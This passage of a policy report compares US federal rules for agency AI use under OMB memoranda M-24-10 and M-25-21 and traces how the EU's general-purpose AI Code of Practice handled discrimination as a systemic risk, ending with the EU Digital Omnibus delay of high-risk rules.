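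### A fraud detector in a benefits program

Detecting fraud against government services was on OMB's list of AI uses presumed to affect people's rights. A federal agency that bought software to score disability benefit claims for signs of fraud would therefore have had to follow all the required practices, unless its chief AI officer determined that the software didn't belong in that category.

The impact assessment would state the software's purpose and how the agency would measure its benefit, perhaps by the money recovered per investigation. It would also identify who could be harmed and where the training data came from. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the software. The agency would then test the software on realistic claims. If the vendor refused access to the model, the agency could submit sample claims and study the scores.

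The agency also had to find out whether the model performed worse for some demographic groups, and whether it relied on a stand-in for a protected trait, such as a postal code that closely tracks race. Suppose the program has 100,000 honest Black claimants and 100,000 honest white claimants, and the software wrongly flags 3,000 of the Black claimants and 1,000 of the white claimants. It clears 98% of honest claimants overall, so the agency would find the disparity only by testing the results for each group separately. The agency would then have had to reduce any disparity that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equity, and stop using the software for decisions if it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination.

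OMB relaxed some requirements for agencies using AI to investigate fraud. They did not have to consult the people they were investigating, though they were supposed to consider consulting civil-society groups or academics about the technology. They also did not have to let claimants opt out, since anyone committing fraud would opt out.

But the agency did have to notify claimants. OMB listed "deeming a transaction fraudulent" among its examples of decisions that required notice. The agency could delay the notice during an active investigation. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and information about any right to appeal.

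### What "safety" meant

The safety risks in M-24-10 were harms from systems that agencies were using, such as a faulty medical device or a badly controlled water plant. OMB limited the memorandum to risks that arise when an agency relies on an AI system's output. A model's size or general capability did not make it "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and OMB told agencies not to treat any system as too simple to be covered. The rules could therefore cover a basic statistical model, like one that Friedler and Selbst describe at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which scores patients' health risks, but would not cover even the most powerful language model if an agency used it only to edit internal memos.

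The safety list mentioned the design of hazardous chemicals and biological agents, which also worries people who work on frontier risks. But it covered an agency's own use of AI for that work, not the chance that a company's model might help someone else do it.

OMB's guidance covered dual-use foundation models, the subject of the order's reporting duty, only in its recommendations on buying AI. OMB encouraged agencies to write testing and safeguards into contracts for these models and to ask for red-team results. It suggested testing for risks including discriminatory outputs, which the order's interim list of risks for compulsory reports had left out.

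M-24-10 therefore only weakly combines civil-rights protections with rules for frontier models. Its rights provisions were binding, but its frontier provisions were only a few lines of advice to purchasing officers. It is better understood as part of the rights half of Executive Order 14110, issued as a separate document with its own statutory basis. Its treatment under Trump shows how rights provisions fared when they were largely separate from rules on frontier models.

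### The replacement of April 2025

OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. In a White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) merged the two categories into one, high-impact AI. It covers systems whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. Much of the old structure survived:

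| Safeguard | M-24-10, 2024 | M-25-21, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, with cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk | Kept |
| Testing before use | Required | Required | Kept |
| Independent review | By someone outside the development team | By someone outside the development team | Kept |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required | Kept |
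| Human review and appeal | For rights-impacting AI, where practicable | For all high-impact AI, when appropriate | Kept, with wider coverage |
| Continuing human review | At least once a year | Periodic, where feasible | Weakened |
| Action on discrimination | Reduce unlawful discrimination, harmful bias and loss of equity | Describe plans to reduce expected harms such as unlawful discrimination; monitor for breaches of civil-rights law | Weakened |
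| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate | Weakened |
| Excluding a listed use | Chief AI officer decides and reports to OMB | Another official may decide and notify the chief AI officer | Weakened |
| Comparing performance across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No requirement | Removed |
| Notice of a decision against someone | Required for rights-impacting AI | No requirement | Removed |
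| Choosing a human instead | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Only in pilot programs, when possible | Removed for regular use |
| Pilot programs | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer | New exemption |

The agency with the fraud detector would still have to assess, test, review and monitor it, but would no longer have to compare error rates for Black and white claimants. It could report that the software cleared 98% of honest claimants without ever discovering that most of the mistakes affected one group. The agency would have to include in its impact assessment any data about protected groups and any plans to reduce unlawful discrimination, but it would have little basis for such plans if it had not measured a disparity.

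The 2025 memorandum also made a smaller change in the same direction. The 2024 memorandum's list of ways AI can create risk included outputs that "have a discriminatory effect", whereas the 2025 list refers to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The new wording fits Trump's order, later that month, to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.

On paper, the right to appeal was weakened less than the notice requirement. Langevin, in a comparison published by the Federation of American Scientists, treats the right to appeal as narrower than before (Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*). In one respect it is broader, because agencies must now offer human review for any high-impact AI, including systems that the 2024 memorandum would have classed only as safety-impacting. Under other rules, claimants will usually learn that a benefit has stopped,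 but without the notice they may not learn that software flagged the claim and so may not think to challenge the software.

The two memoranda state the test for waivers in identical words, although Langevin also describes the new test as more permissive. OMB loosened the rules more by changing which systems they cover. In 2024 it presumed that a listed system was covered if it would "control or significantly influence" a decision. In 2025 it presumed so only if the system was a principal basis for the decision. A fraud score that sends a claim to a human investigator clearly influences the outcome, but under the 2025 wording an agency could argue that the investigator's findings were the basis for stopping the benefit. That argument should not always succeed, because OMB also said that AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees the decision.

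OMB also shortened the list of presumed uses. Friedler and Selbst note that it dropped election systems and many uses in education. It also removed emotion detection and decisions about child custody. An agency must still follow the rules for such a system if it meets the general definition, but officials now have to decide for themselves whether it does.

Friedler and Selbst nevertheless find the continuity more striking than the changes. The new administration kept chief AI officers, minimum practices, public inventories and the rule that agencies must stop using systems that do not comply. Friedler and Selbst argue that a government needs instructions like these to function. That need, together with the statutes, probably explains much of the continuity, since the same administration withdrew guidance on tenant screening and federal contractors' hiring, which it did not need to run its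 own software. OMB kept the procedures but removed the advice on dual-use foundation models and most of the parts specifically about equity, so including both subjects in the same document did not protect either.

### Rules for buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI, so safeguards often depend on what their contracts let them demand from vendors. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies identified the developer.

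In September 2024 OMB issued a companion memorandum, M-24-18, which required purchases of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI to comply with M-24-10. Its replacement, M-25-22, was issued the same day as M-25-21 and requires contracts for high-impact AI to ensure compliance with the new minimum practices. It also directs agencies to bring together staff from fields such as law, privacy, civil liberties and technology when planning a purchase, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*.

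A third purchasing memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, applies Trump's order against "woke AI" to contracts for large language models. Under it, agencies should obtain documents such as a vendor's acceptable-use policy and make sure users can report answers that violate the order's principles.

### What the inventories show

Agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, although the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies need not list theirs individually. Agencies kept submitting entries for 2024 after the first count, so published growth rates differ:

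| | 2024, first count | 2024, later count | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported uses | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses subject to minimum practices | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Share of all uses | 13% | 16% | 12% |

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) compares the 2025 total with the first count, an increase of 105%. The increase is 69% when measured from the later total, which appears in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Even 69% overstates the growth. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to report research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the increase was about 51%.

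NASA also accounts for some of the fall in the share of uses under the stricter rules, because it reported hundreds of uses, only one of them high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. The VA reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, many of them medical.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses by name across 2024 and 2025 to see whether agencies were relabeling systems to avoid the rules. Of the uses that agencies had labeled rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement, including software that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, agencies said the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. Another eight uses had neither label in 2024 but were labeled high-impact in 2025.

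This is evidence of some loosening, but not of large numbers of uses leaving the rules. The matching could not cover uses that agencies had renamed or reported for the first time. Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses that fell into a category presumed to be high-impact but that they had decided were not. Friedler told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that it is hard to tell when AI is the "principal basis" for a decision, because it usually informs a human's decision. She said it would be easier to ask whether AI was part of the process. The 2024 definitions, which she had worked on, also used the phrase "principal basis."

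The inventories are also incomplete. Brookings notes that they omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office Trump set up in 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the Internal Revenue Service had 126 active AI uses in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt research projects.

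### Compliance before and after the 2026 deadline

Few of the systems covered by M-24-10 met all its requirements on time. Of the 227 uses in the first 2024 count, 206 received extensions of up to a year, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700*. Agencies most often asked for more time to complete independent evaluations and impact assessments and to reduce emerging risks. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, had already reviewed 31 agencies' compliance plans and found only one encouraging pattern, the wide use of NIST's risk framework (EPIC's *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*).

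Those extensions would have ended by 1 December 2025. The 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, removed the 2024 protections and gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to adopt a shorter list of practices. As a result, the full 2024 protections never became compulsory for most of the systems in the first count.

After the new deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. Their findings, in FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, varied widely:

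- **Veterans Affairs** filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses. It retired four others or moved them back to development.
- **Labor** said it had met every requirement. It listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.
- **NASA** said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished.
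- **State** retired one use. It gave no information about appeals for its other two.
- **The Environmental Protection Agency** reclassified one use as not high-impact. Its only deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements.
- **Energy** reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, which were versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant.
- **Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation** had not published updated inventories and did not respond.

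The silence from Homeland Security and Justice matters most for civil rights, because both departments use AI in policing and immigration. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. The department had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, though agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

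Formal waivers were rare. FedScoop described only one, at the Energy Department, which had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Agencies needed waivers less when they could reclassify a system or leave a field blank.

Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a little-known website's tally of the same data, found an appeal process listed for only 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. A missing entry does not prove that no process exists, and many of the 445 systems were not yet in use. Still, outsiders could seldom confirm that a system had an appeal process, the safeguard that had best survived the change of memoranda.

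Completed fields do not prove good practice either, since agencies describe their own systems. An agency can complete an impact assessment that overlooks the main risk. According to GAO, the guidance as of January 2026 also did not fully address eight of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

In April 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) found that agencies had made progress on paper in the first year of M-25-21 but that gaps remained in practice. It blamed scarcer resources, unclear requirements and ideological pressure. Staffing is probably part of the problem. Agencies did not advertise many of their specialist AI jobs until 2024 or later, and Brookings points out that recent hires were among the easiest to dismiss when the administration cut the workforce in 2025. Neither organization attributes the delays to competition from work on frontier models.

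## Drafting the EU Code of Practice, November 2024 to July 2025

The AI Act left open whether developers of the most capable models must treat discrimination as a systemic risk. The drafters of the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for model developers, were the first who had to decide. They initially put large-scale discrimination on the list of risks that every signatory would have to assess. In March 2025 they moved it to an optional list, and in July, after protests, they partly reversed the change.

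### Who wrote the Code

The Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to chair four working groups and write the Code. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald led work on assessing systemic risks, Yoshua Bengio on technical ways to reduce them, and Marietje Schaake on how companies should govern them. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is one of the best-known scientists warning of catastrophe from AI, and Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. No group was dedicated to fundamental rights, so how the Code treated them depended largely on its list of systemic risks.

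The experts published three drafts, on dates listed in the chronology *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) came out on 14 November, and their *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 19 December. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed on 11 March.

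Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They came from companies, universities, civil society and governments, and could comment in writing and discuss the drafts in working groups. The drafters allowed only two weeks for comments on the November draft, just under four weeks over Christmas for the December draft, and less than three weeks for the March draft. They received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the November draft and 336 on the December draft.

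Companies that develop general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. In March 2025 the Commission said the chairs planned to hold extra workshops for civil society. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief from the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio and Goodger (2025) cite a finding by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to the process. They add that experts in the working groups saw the Commission become less open around the time of the March draft. None of these accounts identifies a company that asked the drafters to remove discrimination from the code.

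Developers could refuse to sign the code, which gave them more influence than the workshops did. The chairs knew that a code without the leading companies' signatures would be close to useless.

### How discrimination moved off the main list

The table compares the three drafts with the final text. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
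|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | CBRN; cyber offense; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | CBRN; cyber offense; loss of human oversight; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | CBRN; cyber offense; loss of control; harmful manipulation | CBRN; cyber offense; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
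| Discrimination | Main list | Main list | Optional list | Example of a risk to fundamental rights |
| Privacy | Example of a further risk | Second list | Optional list | Example of a risk to fundamental rights |
| Duty regarding risks off the main list | Signatories "may" identify them | Signatories must consider them | Signatories select them if they are foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Signatories must list possible risks of five types, analyze them and keep those that are systemic |

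The November draft had one line on discrimination, which covered large-scale illegal discrimination against individuals, communities or societies. The drafters also asked participants which risks to add, and how to treat AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images made without consent.

Rights groups were unhappy even then. CDT Europe, the Brussels branch of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told the drafters that they had their priorities backwards. It argued that researchers had repeatedly documented bias in existing models, while there was little evidence in 2024 that models added much to the danger of biological or cyber attacks, so a company with limited staff might spend its effort on the wrong risks. CDT Europe also wanted to delete the words "large-scale", because companies might ignore discrimination against small minorities, and "illegal", because it was unclear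 how discrimination law applied to models.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from the company that hosts much of the world's open AI software, raised a similar concern about resources. It also warned that companies might mishandle risks with stronger evidence if they assessed the model without considering the context of its use. These complaints are the clearest case so far of the two subjects competing for the same resources. Different departments had done the two kinds of work under Biden's executive order, but one company's testing team would have to do both under the Code.

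The December draft kept large-scale discrimination among the five main risks, although Torchio and Goodger describe the draft as making it optional. A model could cause such discrimination, the draft explained, if many organizations used it in important automated decisions or if many firms built products on it and passed on its illegal patterns. The drafters excluded deliberate misuse. They put other rights risks, such as surveillance and privacy violations, on a second list that signatories had to consider. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* contrasts this lighter duty with the treatment of cyber offense, but the duty was still firmer than the "may" in the November draft.

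In December the drafters had also published their practical criteria for putting a risk on the main list. International frameworks should recognize the risk, model developers should be able to assess it, and someone should already have assessed at least part of it. Discrimination fit all three criteria well.

In March the drafters dropped those criteria and moved discrimination from the main list to the optional one. It was the only risk removed from December's main list, though rights were not singled out, since the optional list also included major accidents, threats to critical infrastructure and financial instability. The change mattered most for what the March draft called systemic risk tiers, the levels of danger that a company defines in advance and uses to decide whether a model is acceptable. Companies had to set tiers for the four main risks, which covered help with bioweapons,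 but not for any others they chose to assess, such as discrimination.

### The legal argument for four risks

The drafters gave their reasons in notes to the March draft and in later statements. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It creates no such duty for other risks, however serious they are.
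2. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which means capabilities at the level of the most advanced models.
3. A risk is therefore not systemic if much weaker models pose it to about the same degree.
4. Weaker models discriminate too, and most of the harm occurs downstream, when an organization uses a model to make decisions about people.
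5. Other laws already deal with those uses, including the Act's own rules for high-risk systems and the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets.
6. Discrimination therefore does not belong on the list that every signatory must assess.

The chairs defended the second step again when they finished the Code. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said the core of the definition was specificity to the most advanced capabilities. They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, and they urged the Commission to enforce its rules only for risks specific to the frontier. A short list of extreme risks suits their aim of placing demanding duties on a handful of companies.

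The fifth step is the weakest legally, because Article 3(65) has no exception for risks that other laws cover. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime, yet nobody proposed taking CBRN risks off the list for that reason. Overlap with other laws may be a sensible basis for setting priorities, but it doesn't determine whether a risk is systemic.

### The Act's negotiators object

On 25 March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. They included Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member-state governments during Spain's presidency. The other six were current and former members of Parliament from the center-right, the Social Democrats, the liberals and the Greens. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, was not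 among them.

The eight wrote that they had never meant the assessment of risks to rights and democracy to be voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the top category with the question of which risks their developers must assess. A model's capabilities help determine whether it belongs in the category, but the Commission can also place it there because of its reach. Once a model is in the category, its developer must assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. They compared this to the EU's law on online platforms, which requires sufficiently large platforms to assess a fixed set of risks. They also argued that, constitutionally, only legislators may settle the essential rules of a law, so a voluntary code could not narrow them.

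Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) took up the argument three days later in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Caroli had advised Benifei during the negotiations, and her two co-authors were taking part in the Code's working groups. The three used the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as a test case. Judging by its maker's statements, R1 used too little computation to cross the Act's threshold, but the Commission could still designate it because it had many users. Under the March draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code without addressing the harmful bias testers had found in R1.

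The wording of Article 3(65) is a problem for the negotiators. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" describes the risk, not the models in the category. The article separately requires the risk to have a significant effect on the EU market, and it mentions reach only as one way this can happen. If every risk from a designated model counted, the word "specific" would be redundant. EU courts interpret a law mainly from its text, context and purpose, and give little weight to negotiators' recollections.

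The DeepSeek example is a better argument because it concerns how the Act's provisions fit together. If the Commission designates a popular model that is not at the frontier, the narrow reading could leave its developer with few or no risks to assess. It would be odd for lawmakers to allow such designations if they achieved so little. The preamble, which lists harmful bias among systemic risks, also supports the negotiators' position. A court could reasonably decide either way, and no EU court had ruled on the question when the drafters made their choice.

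### CDT Europe and the civil-society letter

A week before the negotiators replied, CDT Europe had published *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), which disputes several steps of the argument, including the factual claim that discrimination has little to do with advanced capabilities. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. This reply works even on the narrow reading, because the harm grows with a model's size. It doesn't settle the matter, since a risk can grow with capability and still be present in weaker models.

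CDT also pointed out that the drafters' reading was inconsistent, because it would require a company to report a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident but not to look for the danger beforehand.

Much of CDT's reply concerns the other laws that were supposed to fill the gap:

| Law the drafters relied on | Gap that CDT identified |
|---|---|
| AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | They do not cover every product built on a large model, and a product's maker often cannot change the model underneath |
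| AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | Most private companies do not have to write one |
| Data-protection law | Regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a model |
| Digital Services Act | Its risk assessments cover only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| Digital Markets Act | It applies to designated "gatekeepers" and does not require them to assess risks to rights |

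The first gap affects the maker of a CV-ranking tool, who must look for bias in the product but did not train the underlying model. The March draft required the model's developer to document how it looked for bias in the training data, but not to share that documentation with the tool maker.

By 28 March a wider group, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's-rights group 5Rights and CDT Europe, had also written to Virkkunen. *Civil society's urgent warning* objected to the downgrading of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images as well as discrimination. It noted that outside assessors would examine only the risks a developer had selected, so a developer that left out discrimination would face no outside check on it. The group also worried that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

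The drafters had defended the March text partly by arguing that compliance would be easy because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories replied that these frameworks were inadequate. The drafters' accompanying explainer listed the frameworks of nine companies, and according to the letter only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse, so a list based on existing company practice would have the same gaps.

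The Future Society, the think tank closer to the safety camp, also signed. It asked the Commission to restore the rights risks even though the Code's four main risks already gave it what it wanted. Its support is better evidence of mutual support than anything the American order's defenders offered. But it is one organization, and most of the other signatories worked mainly on rights, children or digital policy.

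Critics on the rights side also cited international practice. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues note that the Act's preamble takes its list of systemic risks almost entirely from the G7's 2023 code for advanced AI, which covers harmful bias and privacy. They add that the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio edited, includes bias among the risks of general-purpose models. The Act requires drafters to take international approaches into account, but it doesn't require them to copy the lists.

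### What the final text requires beyond the four risks

The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same four "specified" risks as in March, which signatories must treat as systemic for every model the chapter covers. But it replaces the optional list with a compulsory search for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

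The search has three steps. A signatory first lists potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It must draw on a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. It must also consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel.

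The company then analyzes the nature and sources of each risk. The Code lists "discriminatory bias" among the sources, along with capabilities that could cause serious and persistent violations of fundamental rights. Finally, the company decides which risks are systemic under the Act, meaning that they are specific to high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market, and can spread at scale. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that signatories are expected to go through the process for each major decision, such as releasing a new model.

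The developer of the model behind the CV-ranking tool would have to consider discrimination in the first step. Employers across Europe might use the model to rank applicants, so the risk could well affect the market and spread through many products. But the developer could argue that older models rank CVs with the same bias, conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, and stop the assessment there. It would more easily reach the opposite conclusion if its model ran entire recruitment campaigns by itself and older models could not, because the discrimination would then depend on a new capability.

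If a company does find that discrimination is a systemic risk, its duties are substantial. It must:

- write scenarios of how the harm could happen;
- test the model with methods that are at least state of the art;
- estimate how likely and how severe the harm is;
- set criteria for an acceptable level of risk;
- hold back or restrict the model, or reduce the risk, if the model does not meet them.

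The main difference from the four specified risks is that the company may use other criteria where measurable capability tiers would not suit the risk.

The final text still ranks the risks in effect, because a company can decide that discrimination is outside the definition of systemic risk but cannot exclude cyber offense. Torchio and Goodger, who welcome the text because they think it no longer ranks the risks, are therefore too generous, but they are right that it improved. The March draft only required a company to consider the optional list "as appropriate". The final text requires it to go through the search for risks and describe the process in its Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office when it releases a model. The Office can ask why a company excluded discrimination. It can also, without rewriting the Code, publish findings on bias in large models, which signatories would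 have to take into account.

The Code also sets deadlines for the serious-incident reports that the Act requires. A signatory that learns its model was involved in a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights must send a first report within 15 days. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 for a death.

The letters probably influenced these changes, since the drafters restored much of what the letter writers had asked for, although they did not return discrimination to the main list of risks. Companies also won concessions on the frontier side. The December draft had a separate commitment to protect whistleblowers. The final text instead gives not retaliating against them as one example of a healthy risk culture, and the chairs asked the AI Office to set up its own reporting channel. The drafters therefore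 weakened both the rights and the frontier provisions, but the only risk they removed from the main list was on the rights side.

### Who signed

By 30 July 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to sign the whole Code. The Commission's first list of more than two dozen companies also included Amazon, IBM and Cohere, but no Chinese developers. According to Torchio and Goodger, the AI Office promised signatories a year's grace for new models and more lenient treatment when it considered fines. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Office could not start enforcing the model rules until August 2026 in any case.

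Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission accepted this and said xAI would have to show in other ways that it met the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. This established that a company could choose which chapters to sign, which had been unclear when the Code came out. The outcome helped civil-rights protections, because the chapter xAI signed includes the search for risks to fundamental rights. If the drafters had put rights in a separate chapter, xAI or any other company could have declined to sign it.

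Meta refused to sign at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Removing discrimination from the main list did not persuade Meta. It may have made signing easier for other companies, but no signatory has said publicly that the list determined its decision.

### What companies publish about bias

The final Code requires a signatory to publish summaries of its safety framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full versions go to the AI Office. Outsiders see only what companies publish, so they cannot tell whether a company considered discrimination and dismissed it or barely considered it.

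Published safety frameworks mostly leave out discrimination. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracks three categories of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, bringing it closer to the Code's four risks, but did not add discrimination. Cohere's framework of February 2025 is an exception. It covers discriminatory outcomes as well as malicious uses such as child sexual exploitation, and it may be the unnamed framework that the civil-society letter exempted from its criticism.

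Templates may reinforce the Code's focus on four specified risks over discrimination. In August 2025 the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an example *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) that draws mainly on the Code. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer that wants to address potential catastrophic risks. A company that started from this template would have the four risks well covered but would need to do more of its own work on discrimination.

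Some of the same companies do test for bias. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both included results from BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes, in the system cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the technical reports that accompany new models. In BBQ, the model reads about a situation involving, say, an old person and a young one, and has to answer which of them was forgetful. When the description gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and a biased model picks the old person. The test is useful, but it does not show whether the model would rank two equally good CVs differently. Neither company set a BBQ score that would stop a release, but both had thresholds for help with biological weapons that triggered stronger safeguards.

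Public benchmarks cover the Code's priorities very unevenly. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. In the study's first version, 53.7% of the questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 28.9% concerned discriminatory bias. Coverage was 0.4% for loss of control and 0.8% for cyber offense. The study found no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously.

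A revised version of the study averaged the results across benchmarks and ranked unreliable performance second, at 31.2%, so the figure for bias depends heavily on the method. Counting questions is also a poor guide to what leading developers can measure, because they test for cyber and biological risks with long practical exercises and expert trials, many of which are private and would not appear among public benchmarks. But the study weakens one possible excuse for leaving discrimination out. A signatory that wanted to assess bias could start with thousands of existing questions, while to assess loss of control it would have to build many of the tests or pay a specialist to build them.

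## Europe delays its high-risk rules while its model rules take effect, 2025–2026

In July 2025, a week before the final Code of Practice came out, more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The companies, which included Airbus, ASML and the model developer Mistral, wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused, and the model duties began on 2 August 2025 as planned. In November the Commission proposed delaying only the high-risk rules.

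### From proposal to law in eight months

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) came out on 19 November 2025, alongside proposed changes to data-protection law. It would delay the high-risk rules until the Commission decided that technical standards and other aids were ready, followed by six months' notice for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and a year's notice for AI in regulated products. If the Commission never made that decision, the rules would start in December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

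In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli (2025) pointed out that this arrangement gave companies that wanted more time a reason to slow work on the standards they help write. Caroli also questioned putting the postponement in the same bill as changes that Parliament was likely to fight over. The Commission could have proposed the delay separately, and legislators might have passed it within a couple of months. Combining the delay with the other changes put pressure on them to accept the whole bill before 2 August 2026, when the original high-risk rules would otherwise take effect.

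The Digital Omnibus therefore worked much like the American omnibus bills that Krutz studied. Its core was the delay, and legislators attached a measure that the Commission had not proposed. After manipulated sexual images of real people, made with xAI's chatbot Grok, spread on X in early 2026, Parliament and the Council added a ban on AI systems that make such images.

On 16 June, the European Parliament (2026) approved a text that replaced amendments it had adopted in March. The Council approved the text on 29 June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). That was six days before the deadline. Legislators had dropped the Commission's condition and given the high-risk rules what White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls a fixed timeline.

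### The timetable before and after

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Bans on systems that make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| AI training for staff | 2 February 2025 | Weaker duty since 27 July 2026 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
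| Duties on models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
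| Fundamental rights impact assessments | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one national testing program ("regulatory sandbox") per country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

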